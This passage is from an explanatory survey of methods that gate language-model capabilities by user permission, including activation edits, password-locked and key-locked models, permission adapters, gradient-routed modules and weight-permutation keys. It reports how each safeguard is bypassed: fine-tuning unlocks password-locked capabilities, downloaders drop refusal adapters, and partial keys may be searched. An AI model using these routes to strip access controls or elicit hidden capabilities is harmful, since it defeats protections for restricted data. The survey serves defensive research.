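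Sun and colleagues tested both versions on medical, financial, logistics and personnel documents, with four levels of permission for each role. The model had the document in its context, including fields the user wasn't allowed to see. Leakage is the share of answers that revealed forbidden information, and F1 measures how accurately and completely the answers gave the permitted facts. ControlNet is an earlier method that uses a LoRA adapter to steer the model toward refusals or safe answers.

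| Method | Llama-3.1-8B leakage | Llama-3.1-8B F1 | Qwen2.5-7B leakage | Qwen2.5-7B F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 96.8% | 0.853 | 97.0% | 0.773 |
| Rules in the system prompt | 9.0% | 0.832 | 42.2% | 0.538 |
| ControlNet | 1.0% | 0.616 | 17.7% | 0.617 |
| PERMIT, offset | 0.0% | 0.828 | 2.5% | 0.804 |
| PERMIT, gated | 0.1% | 0.819 | 11.0% | 0.711 |

The offset version leaked least on both models and still answered well. When Llama was prompted to ignore its restrictions, leakage rose to 1.0% with the offset version, compared with 14.0% with rules in the system prompt. The offset version worked best at moderate strength in the middle and later layers, and editing three layers worked better than editing one or many.

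The results are good, but the comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, which is to delete the forbidden fields before the document reaches the model. A database can do this reliably, and the model can't reveal text it never received. Editing activations makes more sense when nobody can separate the fields in advance, as in free-form notes, or when the model learned the information during training, a case the tests don't cover.

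Forbidden information may also reach the output by other routes. The edit changes only a small subspace of the residual stream, and later attention heads can still copy from the document. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and recommend the method as an addition to ordinary access control.

### Why the provider must run the model

Every control in this section is extra code that runs alongside the model, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out, as they can with a filter on finished text. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that attackers can send prompts but can't change the model's parameters or the access policy.

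For the same reason, a company building on a text-only API, such as GPT-6 Astra's, can't add its own probe. A probe also fits only the model it was trained on, so a provider that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model should check whether its probes still work on the fine-tuned version.

The provider can be someone other than the model's developer. For example, a hospital that runs Llama on its own servers can apply PERMIT to its staff, as long as the staff reach the model only through the hospital's software.

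## Capabilities held in removable modules or behind keys

People who download a model can leave out the provider's probes and activation edits, so several groups have tried to build the restriction into the model itself, so that a capability appears only for someone with the right credential. The credential can be a password in the prompt, a file of extra weights, or a secret rearrangement of weights the user already has, and its location largely determines who can bypass the restriction.

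### Passwords in the prompt

A developer can train a model to do a task well only when the prompt contains a password. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, did this to find out whether safety testers could uncover abilities that don't show in a model's ordinary answers. Their training set gives each problem $x$ a weak answer without the password and a strong answer with it:

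$$D = \{(x,\; y_{\text{weak}})\} \,\cup\, \{(\text{password} + x + \text{password},\; y_{\text{strong}})\}$$

For coding, the strong answers came from a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters and the weak ones from a model with 1 billion. After training on both sets of answers, the DeepSeek model wrote code about as badly as the smaller model unless it was given the password.

Fine-tuning easily restored capabilities that had been locked behind a password. On tasks with long answers, such as code and math, training on a single good answer without the password often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Training on one locked subject also unlocked others, even when each had its own password, but training on a subject that had not been locked did little.

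Reinforcement learning with only right-or-wrong scores recovered most of the coding ability but did much worse on math. The locked model imitated a model that could solve almost no math problems, so there were hardly any right answers to reward.

Further training removes the lock so easily because the weights still contain everything needed for a good answer. The password only selects between two trained behaviors, and a few examples are enough to teach the model to give good answers without it. Adding the lock earlier makes it somewhat harder to remove. In a toy task, further training still unlocked small models that had the lock from the start, but it took two to four times as many examples.

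Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SudoLM*, proposed a similar lock as a product feature, for example to let doctors ask medical questions that the model refuses from everyone else. The key is a string of 10 random tokens in the system prompt. Training uses pairs of answers to the same question, a detailed answer and a refusal, and the key determines which one counts as better. For a preferred answer $y_w$, a rejected answer $y_l$ and an input $x$ that may include the key, the loss is

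$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y_l \mid x)}{p_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $p_0$ is the model before this training and $\beta$ sets how far the new model may move from it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct then answered or refused correctly on 99.8% of medical and general questions. On questions about invented authors, where the lock covered a tenth of the authors, it did so 94.75% of the time.

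Liu and colleagues tested the lock with wrong keys of 5, 10 and 20 random tokens, ten of each length, and the model always refused. This is weak evidence that the lock is secure, since nobody would try to guess one of the roughly $10^{51}$ 10-token keys that Llama 3's vocabulary allows. An attacker is more likely to get the key from an authorized user, since all authorized users share the same one, or to fine-tune the model, as Greenblatt and colleagues did.

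### Adapters as permissions

A provider can avoid both problems by keeping the restricted knowledge in a separate file. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan et al., 2024) divides a collection of documents among several LoRA adapters and combines only those a user is allowed to use. The base model stays frozen and never trains on the restricted documents, so no prompt or fine-tuning can extract their contents from it unless the same facts were in its original training data. To delete documents, the provider need only discard or retrain the adapter trained on them.

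Two unrelated systems named LOCKET also use adapters. *LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) reverses AdapterSwap's arrangement. Its base model has every capability, and each adapter makes the model refuse requests that use one of them, such as math or database queries. When a customer logs in, the provider attaches the adapters for the capabilities the customer hasn't paid for.

Refusal adapters reinforce each other. With ordinary merging, a model with several of them attached refused permitted requests too, sometimes answering with nothing but "Sorry, sorry". He and colleagues therefore limit the size of the merged update in each layer. If $\Delta W_i$ is the update from adapter $i$ and $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the most a matrix can lengthen any vector, they compute

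$$\Delta W = \sum_i \Delta W_i, \qquad c = \tau \max_i \lVert \Delta W_i \rVert$$

and multiply $\Delta W$ by $c / \lVert \Delta W \rVert$ whenever its size exceeds $c$. Suppose two adapters have sizes 1.0 and 0.9 and push in exactly the same direction. Their sum has size 1.9, and with $\tau = 0.8$ the software scales it down to 0.8.

To resist jailbreaks, each adapter is trained to refuse even after the activations are given the small change that most encourages the forbidden answer. In tests on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the strongest automated jailbreak succeeded 3 to 5% of the time, compared with 68 to 97% for password-locked versions of the same models. Any answer without words such as "sorry" counted as a success, even a useless one, so both rates may be too high.

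He et al. assume that customers can only send prompts. Someone with the weights could get every capability by leaving off the refusal adapters. In AdapterSwap, by contrast, leaving off an adapter removes knowledge.

Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, use the name LOCKET for a system that protects personal data. They train one adapter on an organization's original documents and another on a version with names and other details masked. A request can begin with a secret token, and a small trained network reads the model's activation at that token to choose the adapter. Because of the causal mask, later text in the prompt cannot affect this activation or change the choice. The software then removes the token and runs the request with the chosen adapter. The extra pass needed to read the activation adds less than 4% to the response time.

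The routing network chose the intended adapter every time in the evaluations. In the leakage test, an attacker received court cases with a person's name hidden and 50 candidates for the name. With the token, the attacker picked the right name 52.6% of the time using Qwen3-8B and 65.8% using Gemma-2-2B. Without the token, the rates were 7.5% and 6.3%, compared with 2% for random guessing.

Some information still leaks because masking names doesn't hide everything about a document. An attacker without the token could tell better than chance whether a document had been in the training data (0.63, where 0.5 is chance). The attacker could not do this when the second adapter used differential privacy, which adds noise during training.

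If someone steals the token, the organization can replace it and retrain only the routing network. But like any software gate on a removable module, the token offers no protection against anyone who has the adapter files.

### Separate modules from the start of training

Developers usually add adapters after pretraining, when the base model may already have learned the capability they want to restrict. The most reliable way to prevent this is data filtering, or training a model without the relevant documents. But a company that wants five versions with different capabilities has to train five models. Unlearning, which tries to remove a capability from a trained model, takes much less compute, but fine-tuning often reverses it.

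Boglioni and colleagues suggested confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training. A technique called gradient routing does this. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes it as applying masks to the gradients that depend on the training data. In its simplest form, an example $z$ updates a group of weights $w_g$ by

$$w_g \leftarrow w_g - \eta\,\alpha_g(z)\,\nabla_{w_g} L(z)$$

where $\alpha_g(z)$ is 1 if the example may train that group and 0 if it may not.

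In July 2026, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, applied this to whole domains of knowledge. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small MLP for each restricted domain beside the ordinary MLP in every layer. The combined output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}), \qquad m_1 = 1, \quad m_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

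where $E_1$ is the ordinary, or core, MLP and $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules. Unlike the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, the modules have no router. During training, the label on the data determines which ones run, and afterwards the provider decides.

Training follows two rules:

1. **General text** always runs through the core MLP and updates it, together with the attention blocks and all other shared weights. With probability $p_{\text{cr}}$, the software also runs and updates one random module, so that the model gets used to having modules switched on.
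2. **Text from a restricted domain** runs through the core MLP and that domain's module. It always updates the module, but updates the shared weights only with probability $p_{\text{as}}$.

To remove a domain, the provider sets its $m_i$ to zero. The separation isn't complete. In the main experiments $p_{\text{as}}$ was 0.5, so half of the virology batches also trained the shared weights.

### Measuring what a removed module takes with it

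Roland and colleagues compare losses through a compute ratio. They train an ordinary model on all the data and record its loss $L(s)$ on a domain after $s$ training steps. If another model has loss $\ell$ on that domain and the ordinary model ends at $\ell_0$, then

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell)}{L^{-1}(\ell_0)}$$

A ratio of 0.6 means the model predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. The ideal ratio is at least 1 for permitted domains and 0 for removed ones.

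Such a ratio can correspond to a small difference in loss. If loss fell in proportion to $s^{-0.1}$ (an invented exponent), a ratio of 0.6 would mean a loss only 5% higher. The ratio is useful for comparing methods, but it doesn't show whether a model can still help with a dangerous task.

The first experiment used a 26-million-parameter model and children's stories sorted by topic. Four topics had modules, which gave five capability profiles: general stories only, or general stories plus one of the four topics. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtering, and with LoRA adapters and full fine-tuning, both applied to a model trained only on general stories. They also compared it with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text. The last column shows the result after fine-tuning the model on 128 short passages from each removed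 topic.

| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.780 | 0.870 |
| GRAM | 0.938 | 0.952 | 0.766 | 0.855 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.841 | 0.928 | 0.692 | 0.774 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.874 | 1.029 | 0.722 | 0.806 |
| MaxEnt | 0.961 | 0.934 | 0.840 | 0.983 |

GRAM closely matched filtering in every column and used one training run instead of five. Fine-tuning undid nearly all of MaxEnt's effect. LoRA had the lowest scores on removed topics, but this is probably partly because its base model was worse at stories in general, since some of its training budget went to the adapters.

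Changing $p_{\text{as}}$ affects scores on both removed and retained topics. When restricted text never updated the shared weights, removed topics scored 0.69 and retained topics 0.88. When it always did, the scores were 0.89 and 1.04. A developer who wants more complete removal therefore has to accept a somewhat worse model for authorized users.

In the second, more realistic experiment, Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and general scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module had 49 million parameters. GRAM again scored about the same as filtering on permitted and removed domains. It also resisted recovery of the removed capability about as well as filtering when they fine-tuned the models on half a million tokens from a removed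 domain, while MaxEnt mostly failed. They note that an attacker with much more data or compute should expect to recover part of the capability, even from a filtered model.

### Where LoRA does equally well

LoRA adapters matched GRAM in the 800-million-parameter comparison. They also performed about as well as GRAM in a series of models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, all tested with only virology retained. In the larger models, filtering removed more of the unwanted domains and fine-tuning recovered less of them, and both GRAM and LoRA followed this trend closely.

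Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger ones also learn facts that appear only in the restricted documents. The trend is encouraging, but the two largest sizes had one run each, and GRAM's virology score at 5 billion parameters did not fit the pattern of the other results. The researchers attribute that score to a setting they should have adjusted for the larger model.

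The researchers also built GRAM with LoRA adapters as its modules, and fine-tuned small MLPs in place of LoRA adapters. At 100 million parameters, the shape of the module made little difference to either method. The training method mattered more, so separating a capability seems to depend on which data updates which weights, rather than on a special property of MLPs.

GRAM did better than LoRA at combining domains. With all four modules switched on, the model scored about the same on virology as with one, although it had never trained with all four on. Adding several LoRA adapters together generally made the model worse. Four modules that combine freely give $2^4 = 16$ capability profiles from one training run.

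Any company that trains on text from the web will face incomplete labeling. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data for a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering and LoRA have to treat unlabeled documents as general text, so the shared weights learn from any virology among them. GRAM runs and updates every module on unlabeled text. With all modules switched off, GRAM scored 0.60 on removed domains, while filtering and LoRA each scored 0.85. GRAM's score on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99.

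The proposed explanation, called absorption, is that once labeled papers have made a module good at virology, unlabeled virology papers also train mostly that module. Roland and colleagues haven't tested this directly, and they had to resize the core MLP and the modules to get the result. The labels were also missing from an arbitrary half of their data, whereas a classifier would probably miss the documents that look least like the rest of their domain, which a module seems least likely to absorb.

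### A key that rearranges the weights

GRAM can protect a downloadable model only if the developer deletes the modules before releasing it. An authorized user then needs a separate file. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a Tiered Language Model, which the developer releases in full while keeping only a short key secret.

The key is a list of pairs of attention heads and pairs of MLP neurons, and applying it swaps the two members of each pair. In the 180-million-parameter model, it swaps 2 pairs of heads and 878 pairs of neurons, about 5% of the weights. The members of a pair are always in different layers. Swapping two neurons within one MLP would not change its output, because the MLP sums the contributions of its neurons. A neuron that moves to another layer gets a different input and adds its output at a different depth.

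A developer can't add such a key to a finished model. When El Feghali and colleagues swapped a random 5% of the weights in Qwen3-8B, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. The developer has to train the model from the start to work in both arrangements, in two stages.

**Joint pretraining.** Let $S$ be the weights that the key moves and $R$ the rest. The model processes the same public text in both arrangements, with losses $\ell_{\text{pub}}$ and $\ell_{\text{key}}$, and the two groups of weights follow different gradients:

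$$g_S = \nabla_S\,\ell_{\text{key}}, \qquad g_R = \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla_R\,\ell_{\text{pub}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla_R\,\ell_{\text{key}}$$

The public arrangement also contains the weights in $S$, but its loss never changes them. To lower that loss, training has to make the public model depend mostly on $R$, which leaves $S$ free to change later.

**Private tuning.** The developer freezes $R$ and trains only $S$, with the key applied, on private data. Changing $S$ could still disturb the public model, so the loss includes a penalty for that:

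$$L = \ell_{\text{key}}(\text{private data}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{pub}}^{\text{before}} \,\Vert\, p_{\text{pub}}^{\text{now}}\right)$$

The KL term measures how far the public model's next-token probabilities have moved from what they were before private tuning. In the experiments $\beta$ was 0.1.

El Feghali and colleagues tested three kinds of private data:

| Private data | Model size | With the key | Without the key |
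|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion tokens of Spanish | 650 million | Loss on Spanish fell steadily | No improvement |
| Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers | 650 million | Win rate rose from about 50% to over 85% | Win rate fell to about 15% |
| Biographies of 400 invented people | 180 million | Perfect recall | No recall |

The win rates with and without the key add up to about 100%, which suggests that the judge compared the two arrangements with each other. If so, the fall to 15% doesn't mean the public model got worse. Its loss on ordinary English stayed flat. In another test, a model learned German, Turkish and Spanish one after another, each behind its own key, and kept the earlier languages.

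Pretraining the main models involved running both arrangements at every step, which roughly doubles the compute required. In a separate test at 180 million parameters, running the keyed arrangement only once every 20 steps added about 5% and worked almost as well. The public model also needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same loss, so training with the less frequent keyed runs might take about 11% more compute in total.

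In its most compact form, the key would take about 6 kilobytes, compared with 3 megabytes for a LoRA adapter that learned Spanish about equally well.

### Attacks by someone with all the weights

A Tiered Language Model has to withstand attackers who have all of its weights. El Feghali and colleagues tried three attacks on the model that had memorized the biographies or on similar models.

In the first attack, the attacker had half of the biographies and fine-tuned the public arrangement on them. The model learned that half within a few epochs but recalled none of the other half after 100 epochs, like a model that had never trained on any of the biographies. This is an improvement on passwords, where fine-tuning on a few examples unlocks the rest.

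But the lock protects only what an attacker can't find elsewhere. Someone who wants the public model to write Spanish or follow instructions can fine-tune it on public Spanish text or public instruction data, without recovering anything hidden. The lock is therefore better suited to private records than to general skills.

In another attack, the attacker knows part of the key. Recall stayed near zero until more than 90% of the pairs were right. El Feghali and colleagues compare this to a cryptographic secret, but they measured recall rather than loss. If each correct pair lowered the loss a little, or damaged ordinary text less than a wrong one, an attacker could find the pairs one by one. They list structured searches like this among the attacks they haven't tried, and they offer no proof of security.

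The remaining attack relies on traces left by private tuning. The neurons that the key moves tend to have smaller weights than the others. An attacker who ranked neurons by weight size, and already knew how many to pick, identified them with an F1 score of 0.54, where 1 is perfect. This shortens the list of pairs to search but doesn't reveal which neurons belong together.

A leaked key also cannot be revoked once people have downloaded the weights it unlocks, because nobody can recall those copies. If the model is hosted, the provider can replace a stolen token.

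### Overlapping knowledge, later training and scale

Both GRAM and Tiered Language Models work best when the restricted capability overlaps little with the model's other capabilities. Spanish and invented biographies are easy to separate from English web text, and El Feghali and colleagues describe them as stand-ins for sensitive capabilities that their models are too small to have. Virology is harder to separate because vaccine research and weapons development rely on much of the same knowledge. Removing GRAM's virology module takes away both, while the general biology in the core remains. Even the small model trained on filtered stories scored 0.78 on topics absent from its training data. Refusal adapters have the same difficulty. When He and colleagues used LOCKET to lock general knowledge in Llama-3-8B, the model's math accuracy fell from 28% to 22%.

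Roland and colleagues also measured only how well their models predict text. A fairer test of access control would have a model without its virology module answer expert questions or plan an experiment, then compare its results with those of a filtered model.

Nobody yet knows how well GRAM's separation lasts through later training. Companies turn a pretrained model into an assistant by training it on conversations and rewards. If some of this training covers virology and updates every weight, the core will start to learn what the module was meant to hold. Also routing the later training by domain might prevent this, but Roland and colleagues leave the question open.

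The two arrangements in a Tiered Language Model share weights. If a hospital fine-tunes the whole public version on its own notes, it also changes the weights that the key moves, so a key that worked on the original release may work poorly on the hospital's version.

The models are also very small. GRAM's largest has 5 billion parameters and the largest Tiered Language Model has 650 million, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. There is better evidence that GRAM would work in larger models than that Tiered Language Models would, because GRAM's results tracked those of filtering across a hundredfold range of model sizes.

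GRAM also has the simpler security argument for a company that hosts its own model. Users never receive the modules, and a request that runs without a module can't use what only that module learned. If the company releases the weights without the modules, downloaders must supply the missing knowledge themselves, roughly as they would with a filtered model. Downloaders of a Tiered Language Model already have that knowledge, and its protection depends on nobody finding a way to search for the key.
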